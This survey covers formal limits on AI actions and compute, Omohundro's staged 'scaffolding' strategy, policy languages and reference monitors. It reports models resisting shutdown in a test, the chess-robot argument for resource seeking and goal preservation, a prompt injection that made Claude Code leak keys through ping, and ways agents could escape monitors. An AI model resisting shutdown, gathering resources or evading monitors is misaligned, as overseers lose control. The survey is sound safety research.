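# Formally specified limits on what AI systems may do and compute, and their use in staged deployment

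## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A formally specified limit on an AI system is a rule about what the system may do, or how much computing it may use, written precisely enough for a machine to check whether the system follows it. In staged deployment, developers release AI systems in steps, each under a fixed set of limits, and loosen the limits only after meeting a stated condition. Between 2011 and 2014, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro combined the two in the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy, his proposal for building powerful AI. Developers would first build AI systems proven to stay within narrow bounds. Those systems would help design stronger ones with looser bounds, and the process would repeat.

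Omohundro wanted to take certain options away from the first powerful AI systems, such as acquiring more hardware, so that these systems would not depend on someone having written down human values in a form a machine could follow. He wanted to leave that harder problem until the limited systems could help with it.

### Why a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour

The options he chose to remove come from an earlier argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In slides from 2011, he gave the robot a single goal, to maximise the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats, and worked out the consequences. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so actions that keep it running score higher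 than actions that let someone unplug it. More computing power would improve its play, and more copies of it could play more games. It has a reason to resist a change of goal, because learning checkers would take time from chess, and a reason to rewrite itself, because better algorithms win more games.

This chess machine would defend itself and steal because it searches for whatever actions produce the most chess, not because anyone programmed it to do either. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extends this reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing banks, since nothing in the machine's goal counts against them.

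The robot is a rational agent in the economists' sense. It has a utility function *U*, which gives a score to every possible sequence of observations, and a probability distribution *P*, which predicts observations from actions. At time *t* it takes the action

$$A_t^{*}=\arg\max_{A}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\,U(O_1,\ldots,O_N)\mid H_t,\,A\,\right]$$

where *O*₁ to *O*ₙ are the observations from the first time step to the last, *H*ₜ is everything the robot has observed and done up to time *t*, and *A* ranges over the actions open to it. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average score that *P* predicts, on the assumption that the robot goes on choosing by the same rule afterwards. Hardware, copies and continued operation appear nowhere in *U*. They matter through *P*, because they change which futures the robot can bring about. An agent can leave spare resources idle, so having more of them rarely lowers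 the best score within reach and often raises it. Omohundro stated the results as theorems, under assumptions that include a mind separate from its environment and actions that reliably work: such agents resist shutdown, resist changes to their utility function and seek resources.

No real machine computes this formula. With ten possible observations, ten possible actions and twenty time steps, the straightforward calculation takes about 2 × 10^41 steps. Omohundro (2011), in *Rationally-Shaped Minds*, argued that systems which only approximate the formula show the same drives "in many regimes". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, acknowledges exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

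### How far the argument reaches

An agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The chess robot robs banks because it values only chess. An agent with many goals might gather some resources and stop well short of causing harm. An argument that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe therefore has to show how much power agents would seek and what they would sacrifice for it. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not show this.

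Several attempts at a mathematical proof build on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. In the case Thorstad discusses, it can enter a room on the left, a room on the right with slightly more freedom of movement, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. For any assignment of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour a room over shutdown as favour shutdown over a room, because a room gives the agent more states that could have a high reward. Thorstad answers by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same counting method, most assignments of rewards then favour Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to remove, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent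 will do.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow was even more sceptical about survival in particular. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes a passage in which Gallow declines to give "better than even odds" that an agent with randomly selected desires will make choices that promote its own survival.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the older view. Using decision trees and randomly drawn utility functions, he concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth". It may be of little use for prediction, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is awkward for a staged plan, because the argument is weakest for the small, closely confined systems Omohundro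 would start with and becomes stronger at the later stages, when the limits are removed.

Some experimental evidence also comes from language models, the AI systems that read and produce text. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the most comprehensive test he found, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers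 at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining to them how to let the shutdown happen.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence of catastrophic risk. The task involved no harm, and most cases of resistance came from one model. All three models that resisted also date from 2025. Still, the mechanism looks like the chess robot's, since a model that is switched off can't finish its problems. Whether the models accepted shutdown also depended heavily on the wording of a prompt, while a limit enforced by separate software does not.

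Omohundro's proposal needs only the modest version of the argument, which is that extra hardware, copies or continued running would sometimes help a system with its task in ways its developers did not intend. Thorstad grants that the tests provide some evidence of shutdown resistance in some situations. His criticism does affect how much performance is worth giving up. He argues that technical fixes for the shutdown problem already reduce performance considerably, and a cap on computing power will reduce it somewhat too.

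### The five properties

Omohundro himself had earlier doubted that limits would work. In the transcript of a talk also titled *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2009) predicted that an intelligent system would treat operating-system barriers as problems to work around. He thought that giving the system an aversion to changing its own code would work no better, because it might build proxy agents to run the modified computations. He called keeping such systems from improving themselves "a hopeless task".

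By 2011 he had a more limited aim. The slides from that year sort the possible means of control into external forces such as policing and monitoring, internal preferences, and internal constraints. Among the constraints, Omohundro listed five properties that the creator of a system should prove about it:

1. The program runs only on specified hardware.
2. It uses only specified resources.
3. It reliably shuts down in specified conditions.
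4. It limits self-improvement to specified types.
5. No computation that it starts violates these properties.

Set against the chess robot, the list closes off copying to other machines, gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and unrestricted rewriting. The fifth property deals with the proxy agents of the earlier talk. Self-improvement is no longer something to forbid altogether, only something to confine to named kinds. The systems would still have to be useful: Omohundro, in *Design Principles for a Safe and Beneficial AGI Infrastructure*, describes them as intentionally limited but "still being capable of intelligent problem solving". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

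In an interview from the same year, Omohundro contrasted this with sandboxing, running a possibly dangerous program in a closed simulation. He recalled an experiment in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk human operators into letting him out. Several did, though it cost them fairly large sums of their own money. Omohundro's company, Omai Systems, was instead working on limits based on mathematical proof.

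The next version, *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013), is a post that draws on the preprint of his journal paper *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014). It keeps the limits on hardware, resources and shutdown, and restricts self-improvement so that these limits survive it. It drops the separate rule about computations that the program starts, which seems to be a loss, since a program could leave itself unchanged and launch a second program under no limits. The post adds a fallback in which the system shuts itself down if any measurement of its environment leaves tightly specified bounds. Omohundro also advises developers to choose goals that favour obeying the limits, so that the system has no motive to look for gaps in the proof. His October 2014 talk, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, reduces the constraints to limits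 on hardware, resources, shutdown and self-improvement.

Nearly everything on these lists concerns the machine. A program that runs on a permitted computer and stays within its compute limit could still send an email that does serious harm. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extended the idea to actions in physical, digital and social systems. They argued that people can require safety proofs for recommended actions even from AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands. The wider proposal thus includes both compute limits, which cap how much computing a system may use, and action limits, which restrict what it can do.

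### A small example and its vocabulary

Suppose a company sets up an AI agent to prepare a weekly report. The agent is a language model inside a larger program. As Tarsney describes such systems, a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and the program carries it out and updates it as results come in. The model itself only produces text. To have any other effect, it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names an operation and its inputs. Ordinary software then performs the operation.

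This agent may read the company's files, write reports, and send mail to two addresses, those of the finance director and an outside accountant. It may use 200,000 tokens per report. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a short word or part of a longer one. If *F* is the set of company files, *R* the set of report files, *a*₁ and *a*₂ the two addresses, *c*ᵢ the agent's *i*-th tool call and *k*ᵢ the number of tokens it uses at that step, the rules are:

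- every *c*ᵢ is either read(*f*) with *f* in *F*, write(*r*) with *r* in *R*, or send(*m*, *a*) with *a* equal to *a*₁ or *a*₂, where *m* is any message;
- *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ ≤ 200,000 after every step *n*.

These lines are a formal specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do in a language with exact meaning. The first line is the agent's policy, which sets out the actions it may take and under what conditions. The second is a compute limit. Both are safety properties in the technical sense. Each requires that something never happen, and a violation can be identified at a definite moment, such as when the agent sends mail to a third address. Omohundro's fifth property matters even here, because an agent that could start a second agent with a fresh budget of 200,000 tokens could get around the cap.

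Processing a token takes many floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored to limited precision. In a standard language model, each parameter (a number set during training) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore performs about 200 billion operations per token, and about 4 × 10^16 for a report that uses the whole budget. This is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it runs. Training compute, the computation used to produce the model, is many orders of magnitude greater for a large model. The company's cap limits how long the agent can work on a report but does not affect the model's underlying capability.

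Suppose the company wants to be certain that mail never reaches a third address. A proof can cover every case, while tests cover only the ones someone thought to try. A proof is a chain of statements ending in the claim to be proved. Each statement follows from an assumption or an earlier statement by a fixed rule, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step. Omohundro emphasized that proof checkers are short enough for people to inspect directly, which gives a basis for trusting proofs far more complicated than the checker itself.

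A proof concerns mathematical objects, so someone must first describe the real machine, including its processor, operating system and mail software, in mathematical terms. Logicians and engineers call this description a model, in a different sense from "language model". A world model describes how actions affect the surroundings. The theorem applies to the real world only as far as the description is accurate. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the report-writing agent, that includes the processor, the software that checks each tool call and the proof checker. If the design is sound, the language model is outside the trusted base, so the mail rule holds however badly that model behaves.

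### The wooden form and the arch

*The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) takes the name of its strategy from the way ancient builders made stone arches. A finished arch is stable, but a half-built one falls down, so the builders first put up a wooden form, laid the stones over it, and removed the wood once the arch could stand. The limits on AI systems are like the wooden form, providing stability while people work out the values and institutions that are meant to provide it later.

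Omohundro wanted stages because he thought making powerful AI safe in a general way would probably require help from AI, a problem he called a conundrum. His 2011 slides begin with a system S1, which has provable safety properties and runs on the standard hardware of the day. People use S1 to design a social contract for AI systems, utility functions that reflect human values, and a "global immune system" against accidents and malicious systems. They also use it to design new hardware and a successor system, S2, which is less constrained than S1 but has stronger formal guarantees. S2 then helps to design S3.

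S2 could have both looser limits and stronger guarantees than S1 because it would run on hardware that engineers had designed to support proofs. Nobody designed the computers of 2011 to be easy to describe exactly, so proofs about S1 rest on a doubtful description of its hardware, and S1 has to stay within narrow limits. S1 would also help construct the safety proofs for S2.

The comparison with masonry breaks down in two ways. S1 helps design S2, so an error in S1 could pass into S2, whereas the wood that supports an arch plays no part in the arch's design. AI developers also have no visible sign that the work is complete, as a mason does when the last stone is in, so they need a gate, a stated condition that must hold before they relax the limits or release a more capable system.

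Omohundro acknowledged that the method also puts safe systems at a disadvantage, because harmful systems have no safety limits and can use their resources more efficiently. He concluded that safe systems would need more resources just to keep up. He still preferred to go slowly. When an interviewer asked how he would spend a multibillion-dollar budget to bring about AGI quickly, he replied that he would first fund a roadmap for integrating such systems safely into society.

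Whether a plan like this can work depends on several separate questions. The first is whether people can state the limit they want. It is easy to list two mail addresses but much harder to specify "send nothing confidential", and the policy above allows the agent to mail the whole payroll to the accountant. The second is whether they can enforce the limit and verify that it holds. For the company, this means catching every forbidden tool call and, if a regulator asks, showing that the token counts are accurate. The third is whether they can relax the limit safely. After six months without a violation, the company may want to add a third address or double the budget, and it will have to decide how well those six months predict the agent's behavior under a looser limit.

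## Writing permitted actions as a formal policy

The report-writing agent's policy, a list of three tools and their permitted inputs, lets it mail the whole payroll to the outside accountant. Suppose the company adds a rule that payroll data may go to the accountant only after the finance director has approved the message. Policy languages differ in how much of this rule they can express.

### Lists of tools and arguments

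The simplest policies list the permitted tools and the permitted values of their inputs. Engineers already write these lists for cloud services, in languages such as Cedar, from Amazon, and Rego, from the Open Policy Agent project. A program called a policy engine takes each request (who wants to do what, to which resource) and returns "allow" or "deny".

With a list, the company can only approximate its rule. It can remove the accountant from the permitted recipients, or remove the payroll file *p* from the files the agent may read:

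- send(*m*, *a*) only if *a* = *a*₁; or
- read(*f*) only if *f* is in *F* and *f* ≠ *p*.

Removing the accountant stops all mail to that address, not only payroll mail. Removing the file keeps its figures out of all reports, including those the director would have approved, but does not block a copy of the same figures in another file.

The engine checks one tool call at a time, but the rule depends on how a file, an approval and an email are connected. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, name this as a limit of Cedar, which keeps no memory between requests. Other software can keep the record and pass it to the engine, so that the rule becomes "send(*m*, *a*₂) only if approved = true". The difficult part of the rule is then outside the policy, in the code that sets "approved".

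### Rules about order

Linear temporal logic is a standard language for rules about sequences. It treats a run as a series of steps, with certain basic statements true at each step, such as *pay* (the agent makes a payment) or *approve* (a manager approves one). □φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and ◇φ that it holds at some step from now on. The formula φ W ψ, read "φ weak until ψ", means that φ holds until ψ first does, or forever if ψ never does. "No payment before approval" is then

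$$\neg\,\mathit{pay}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{approve}$$

Small choices change the meaning. The ordinary "until", U, also requires that approval eventually come, so a run in which the manager refuses and the agent never pays would break the rule. Either version restrains only the first payment, because one approval unlocks all later ones. To require a fresh approval each time, the author has to add

$$\Box\,(\mathit{pay}\rightarrow \bigcirc(\neg\,\mathit{pay}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{approve}))$$

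where ○ means "at the next step, if there is one".

For the payroll rule, let *r* stand for "the agent reads the payroll file", *s* for "the agent mails the accountant" and *v* for "the director approves". The company can write

$$\Box\,(r\rightarrow(\neg s\ \mathsf{W}\ v))$$

This formula stops the agent from reading the payroll and then mailing the accountant without approval, however many steps lie in between. It also stops a harmless note telling the accountant that the report will be late. Some leaks still get through. The director may approve an innocent summary, after which the formula permits a different message containing salaries, because *v* doesn't record which message the director approved. Plain temporal logic has no variables, so the company would need a separate statement for every possible message. Also, if a colleague pasted the salaries into an old report last month, the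 agent can read that report and send it on without making *r* true.

Temporal logic is the most common formal basis in this field. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing limits on language-model agents, and found that 13 of them used temporal logic.

### Safety, liveness and harm

A property, in formal methods, is a set of runs, namely those that comply. *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lands in *P*. Writing σ for an infinite run, σ≤*n* for its first *n* steps, *w* for any finite beginning and τ for a continuation:

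$$\text{Safety: } \sigma\notin P \Rightarrow \exists n\,\forall\tau:\ \sigma_{\le n}\,\tau\notin P \qquad\qquad \text{Liveness: } \forall w\,\exists\tau:\ w\,\tau\in P$$

"No payment before approval" is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a violation. "The agent eventually sends the report" is a liveness property, because however long the agent has delayed, it could still send the report later. Software that checks each action can therefore block an unapproved payment when the agent attempts it, but can never establish that the agent has violated the reporting requirement. The company can fix this by setting a deadline, such as "before the agent has used 200,000 tokens", which turns the requirement into a safety property. If a policy doesn't require any action, an agent that does nothing satisfies it.

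Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" more loosely, for any temporal formula that someone can judge on a finished plan, which would include a requirement to send the report.

"Never send this file outside the company" is a safety property that the company can write exactly. With *I* for the set of internal addresses and *f* for the file, the rule is

$$\Box\,\neg\big(\mathrm{send}(m,a)\ \wedge\ a\notin I\ \wedge\ m \text{ contains } f\big)$$

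If "contains" means that the file's bytes appear in the message, a program can check the whole rule using the tool call and a copy of the file. The rule is also narrow, because it doesn't block a retyped table or a summary.

"Do no harm" can be written in the same form. Let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the state of the world after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *H* be the set of harmful states. The rule is then □(*T*(*s*, *a*) ∉ *H*), which is a safety property like the one about the file. The logic can express this rule, but the company doesn't have *T* or *H*. *T* is a world model, and for an email to an accountant it would have to predict what the accountant does with the figures. *H* is a definition of harm, and someone would have to decide whether it includes an accurate report that leads to layoffs. Since nobody can predict such outcomes with certainty, a realistic rule would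 cap the probability of reaching *H*, and someone would also have to choose the cap.

People do write down *T* for small, closed worlds. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which AI planning programs use, an author lists for each action the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). The next state is then

$$T(s,a)=(s\setminus \mathrm{del}(a))\cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

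A formal policy for a robot arm that stacks blocks can list everything that matters and define "harm" as something being on top of the glass block, but nobody has such a list for office work.

### Rules about causes

A policy can avoid some of the failures of the temporal formula if it refers to particular messages and to what went into them. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a system called FORGE that does this. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links two events whenever the earlier one may have influenced the later. Policy authors write rules about the resulting graph in Datalog, a logic language from database research. The payroll rule could look like this:

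```
Payroll(e)  :- FromFile(e, "payroll.xlsx").
Payroll(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), Payroll(d).
Approved(a) :- Body(a, t), DirectorApproved(t).
Deny(a)     :- SendsTo(a, "accountant"), Payroll(a), not Approved(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line marks any event that returns the content of the payroll file. The second spreads the mark to whatever depends on a marked event, and because the rule refers to itself, it covers chains of any length. The third ties the approval to the exact text *t* of the mail, so approving a summary no longer permits a different message. The last line denies the mail if it goes to the accountant, is marked and lacks approval.

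A Datalog engine always finishes with a single answer on a finite set of facts, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of facts. FORGE permits "not" only where the engine can fully evaluate the negated statement first. This restriction, called stratified negation, excludes circular rules such as "deny if not denied".

Palumbo and colleagues' main example concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document that the agent will read. Their rule blocks an email if the recipient is external, untrusted text has influenced the message, and the message contains secrets. The agent may still send an email that meets only two of these conditions. In another of their policies, an agent in a drug-safety system may query official drug-label data only if the query depends on an approval from the agent's own session, so it can't reuse another agent's approval.

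How much Datalog improves on the temporal formula depends on how finely the graph separates causes. Anything in a language model's context, the text it is given to work from, can affect what it writes, so FORGE links each message the model produces to every earlier message in that context. Once the report-writing agent has read the payroll, all its later mails count as depending on it, including the note about the late report. The company gains more from Datalog if one agent reads the payroll and another, with its own context, handles routine letters. A temporal formula over their shared log would capture only that the payroll was read before the letter was written, whereas the graph shows that the letter didn't depend on the payroll.

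Extra links in the graph cause needless denials, and missing links let leaks go undetected. If FORGE's graph begins with the current session, last month's copy of the salaries can still be leaked, because nothing links the old report to the payroll file. Like any check on what has happened so far, these deny rules can enforce only safety properties.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to the data itself, and the label can persist after a session ends. Each piece of data *x* has a set of labels *L*(*x*), and anything computed from several inputs receives all of theirs:

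$$L(y)=L(x_1)\cup\cdots\cup L(x_n), \qquad \mathrm{send}(m,a)\ \text{only if}\ L(m)\subseteq C(a)$$

Here *C*(*a*) is the set of labels that recipient *a* may receive. For the payroll rule, the company labels the payroll file {payroll}, sets *C*(*a*₁) = {payroll} for the director and leaves *C*(*a*₂) empty for the accountant. The director gives approval by declassification, a controlled exception that removes the label from one specific text. If the file system stores labels with files, the salaries the colleague pasted into the old report keep their label, so the agent can't send the report to the accountant.

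Within a single run, Datalog's recursive rules can compute the same labels, and Palumbo and colleagues wrote several label policies this way. One follows the Bell-LaPadula model, in which an agent may read only data at or below its clearance and write only to recipients at or above that level. Under that policy, an agent cleared for payroll could not write to the accountant about anything.

When a language model combines several sources, the only safe assumption is that its output carries all their labels. Labels therefore tend to spread until every piece of data has every label, which makes them useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, calls this label explosion. It suggests measuring how much each input affected the output, for example by removing the input and watching what changes, but treats this as an open problem. Rules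 based on labels also miss data that was never labeled, such as the salaries if someone saves them in a new file without a label. And if the agent emails the accountant every Monday except when salaries rise, a missing email reveals the rise without any message to label.

### Defaults and conflicts

Every policy must specify whether actions that no rule mentions are allowed. Suppose the company's file system gains a tool that creates public links to files. Under default-deny, the agent can't use the tool until someone adds a permission. Under default-allow, it can publish the payroll immediately, because the payroll rule covers only mail. Default-deny is safer but more annoying, because the agent can't finish a task if someone forgot to add a permission it needs.

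FORGE blocks an action if the rules derive Deny for it, and lets it go ahead if they derive Allow and no Deny. If they derive neither, FORGE applies the company's chosen default, which can be either Allow or Deny. Cedar denies by default, but the policies that Mondl and colleagues generated include a rule named "default_allow", which reverses that default. Their system blocks every action if the policy engine itself fails, but this doesn't protect against rules that someone forgot to write.

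Missing facts can also cause wrong decisions, because Datalog treats any statement it can't derive as false. If the logging software fails to record that the agent read the payroll, the engine can't derive Payroll(*a*), so the Deny rule above doesn't apply and, under default-allow, the mail is sent. If the director's approval isn't recorded, the same rule blocks a legitimate mail. A policy author who is more concerned about unrecorded reads than needless denials should require positive evidence that a message is clean before allowing it.

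Rules can also contradict one another. The original policy permits mail to the accountant, while the new rule denies some of it. FORGE resolves such conflicts with deny-overrides, under which a denial takes precedence over a permission, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. In a system that applies the first matching rule, reordering the rules can change what the agent may do. Deny-overrides also means that adding a plain prohibition never permits anything new, so the company can tighten a policy without rechecking its older prohibitions. It can't settle a conflict between duties, such as a rule that every mail to the accountant must include the payroll total and another that none may. The agent then can't mail the accountant without breaking a rule, and someone has to rewrite the rules.

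A refusal isn't always the right response either. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building regulatory duties into agents, specifies each rule's source, its class, the condition to test, when to test it and what to do if it fails. It distinguishes hard rules, which block an action, from soft rules and from rules that pass the decision to a person. The payroll rule probably belongs in the last group, since the director can say yes.

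### From plain language to formal rules

Most companies have their rules in handbooks and contracts, and few employees can write Datalog. Language models can translate the rules into a formal language, but Dantas and colleagues conclude that this step is the bottleneck for the whole field. If the formal rule is wrong, a checker can find no violation in an unsafe plan even when it works correctly. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL were semantically correct, meaning that they described the intended problem.

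The figure comes from *Planetarium*, a benchmark by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.8%, the low end of the range, without examples or extra training. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2%, the high end, after the researchers had trained it on the task. The models received a description of a starting arrangement of blocks, balls or floor tiles and a goal, and had to write both in PDDL. To score an answer, the researchers turned it and a reference solution into graphs, added facts that the goal implied, and tested whether the graphs matched after renaming objects.

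A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's answers and a planner could solve 94.4%, but most of the plans would have solved the wrong problem. Many errors were fairly shallow, though. For example, the models kept declaring types for objects in domains that had none, probably because versions of these puzzles with types are common in their training data.

The range is now out of date for strong models. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on samples of 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of corrections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 93% right without an example and 98% with one, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 100% both ways. The small GPT-4.1-mini got 27% without an example and 42% with one.

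Accuracy is harder to judge on problems with durations and quantities. GPT-5.5 matched the reference exactly in 7% to 13% of these cases and Opus 4.7 in 22% to 25%, while the automatic checks accepted at least 93% of both models' answers. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, so the true rate lies between the two measures. One of the automatic checks used a language model to compare each answer with the description. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 verdicts by hand from a run with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and agreed with 13. The judge had accepted 12 answers, three of them unfaithful, and rejected 12, eight of them faithful.

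Results are much worse when a model has to describe a whole system. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing specifications in TLA+, a language for systems with many interacting parts. The best model produced readable specifications 87% of the time and correct ones 16% of the time, or 26% when the researchers supplied the names that the checking software expected. These results also depend on the grading, because a specification can pass when nothing ever happens in it, or when it defines the property so weakly that nothing could violate it. Across the models, the success rate ranged from 18.7% under the most generous grading to 1.7% once the researchers excluded such empty passes. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the same problem in mathematics, where a tool returns a valid formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

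Single temporal formulas fall in between, at least for small models. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo wrote grammatically valid formulas 51.4% of the time and formulas with the correct meaning 31.4% of the time. Grammar constraints and relevant examples raised these rates to 92.8% and 67.1%, so most of the remaining errors were in meaning.

None of these tests uses a real company policy. Mondl and colleagues came closest by translating 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Another research group had drafted the rules with an AI model and coded 23 of them by hand. In Mondl and colleagues' system, Gemini 3 Pro writes Cedar policies, Cedar's tools check them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second model checks whether the meaning is right. The generated policies cover more of the 88 rules than the handwritten code does.

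A formal policy may also be unusable. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary, non-malicious tasks, and the policies blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The two prohibitions that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. The experiment measured how much of the rulebook the policies enforce, but did not test whether the agent could still do its job under them. The blocks could come from faithful translations of impractical rules or from bad translations of sensible ones, and the count does not show which. The researchers warn that developers may switch off protections that are too narrow.

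Translation has improved quickly for descriptions that already contain every detail, such as Planetarium's ("b1 is on the table"). Company rules are rarely that complete. "Payroll data" might or might not include a department's total salary bill, so a model can write perfect Datalog and still encode the wrong meaning.

### Open-ended actions and words without a formal meaning

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that formal policies have worked in operating systems and browsers partly because these have a well-defined set of actions. An agent, by contrast, may combine tools as it goes, visit any web address and run any sequence of commands. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in ways that, according to the paper, no formal policy language can express. The right policy can also change partway through a task.

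An attack on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code exploited its list of safe commands. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out with ping, a command for testing whether another computer responds. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data, but not before running ping, which was on the list. Ping makes a network lookup to find the address of the computer it tests, and the attacker arranged for that lookup to carry the keys.

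The paper also sets out what a correct translation would be. The plain-language source *N* and the formal policy *P* would have to agree on every decision, in every state the system can reach:

$$\forall s,a:\quad N \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s \iff P \text{ permits } a \text{ in } s$$

No program can check this directly, because *N* is ambiguous and any automated judge of its meaning will sometimes be wrong. The paper still favours explicit policies over trusting the model, since people can read, analyse and tighten them step by step. Several of its authors also built FORGE.

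Developers can respond by limiting an agent to a fixed set of actions. The report-writing agent has three tools and no command line, so the ping attack isn't possible. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by converting each tool call and its context into a record whose fields have a fixed list of possible values. Fields include whether the call sends data out, whether an input came from untrusted text, and whether an approval is still pending. Because the number of possible records is finite, a solver can search them all for gaps and conflicts before deployment. This works well for agents with narrow jobs, which are the ones Omohundro wanted to start with. But it gives up much of what makes a general agent useful, and someone still has to make sure that each record describes the real action correctly.

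People can also review the formal policy before it takes effect. Zhang and colleagues require an administrator's confirmation, and *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) uses Rego partly because non-technical users can read it. Review is especially important because repeated translations of the same text can produce different valid rules, as *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) notes. Palumbo and colleagues suggest checking that every requirement has at least one formal rule and every rule has a basis in the source. A careful reader would notice that the four payroll lines name only one file, but will miss things when checking 88 rules and their interactions.

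To handle a word like "sensitive", the policy's author can declare a classifier, a program that scores text, as an input. FORGE allows this, and Zhang and colleagues use a language model to fill in some of their record fields, though never to make the final decision. The company could then write "no message that the classifier scores above 0.9 goes to an outside address", which has an exact meaning. But the guarantee now covers the classifier's score, not sensitivity, and the classifier joins the trusted base. If it misses 1% of sensitive messages and the agent tries to send 1,000 of them, about ten will get out. An attacker who can keep rewording a message until it passes will succeed much more than 1% of the time.

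All three remedies take time before the agent starts work, and FORGE requires a fixed policy before each run. This suits an agent that prepares the same report every week, but a general assistant gets a different request every few minutes. Some systems have a language model write a new policy for each request. Palumbo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees such a policy matches what the user wanted, and at that pace nobody is likely to read it before the agent starts.

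## Checking each action against the policy as the system runs

The payroll rule needs a program to enforce it on the agent's tool calls. This program, called a reference monitor, runs outside the AI system and checks every proposed action against the policy before the action takes effect. The language model can write any tool call, but the mail software receives only the calls that the monitor releases.

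### From a proposed action to a verdict

Suppose the report-writing agent has read the payroll file and now proposes to mail a summary to the accountant, without the director's approval. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built for Datalog policies, would handle the call like this:

1. Software wrapped around the agent intercepts the call and suspends it, so no mail leaves yet.
2. The monitor waits until its record of events has caught up with everything that may have influenced the call. Without this wait, it could miss a file that the agent read a moment earlier.
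3. It gathers facts about the call (the recipient and the text), about the user for whom the agent is acting, and about the earlier events that led to the call.
4. The policy engine works out what follows from the rules and these facts. Here it derives a denial, because the mail goes to the accountant, depends on the payroll and lacks approval.
5. The monitor blocks the call and sends the agent the reason. The agent can then ask the director for approval and try again.

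If the rules had permitted the mail, the monitor would have released it and added the result to its record. The check adds little delay. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side.

Security engineers have worked with this idea since the early 1970s. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, name the three classic requirements for a reference monitor:

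- **Complete mediation:** the monitor checks every action the policy covers, whatever route the action takes.
- **Tamper resistance:** the agent, and anyone who influences it, cannot alter the monitor or its rules.
- **Verifiability:** the monitor is small and simple enough for people to establish that it works correctly.

Checking every action (complete mediation) is difficult when agents can run code. FORGE intercepts calls in the software that passes them to tools and in common web libraries, so a program that opens its own network connection escapes it. Palumbo and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on the monitor intercepting every relevant action and receiving accurate facts. They also exclude policies that let the agent modify the policy itself, since such an agent could grant itself permission.

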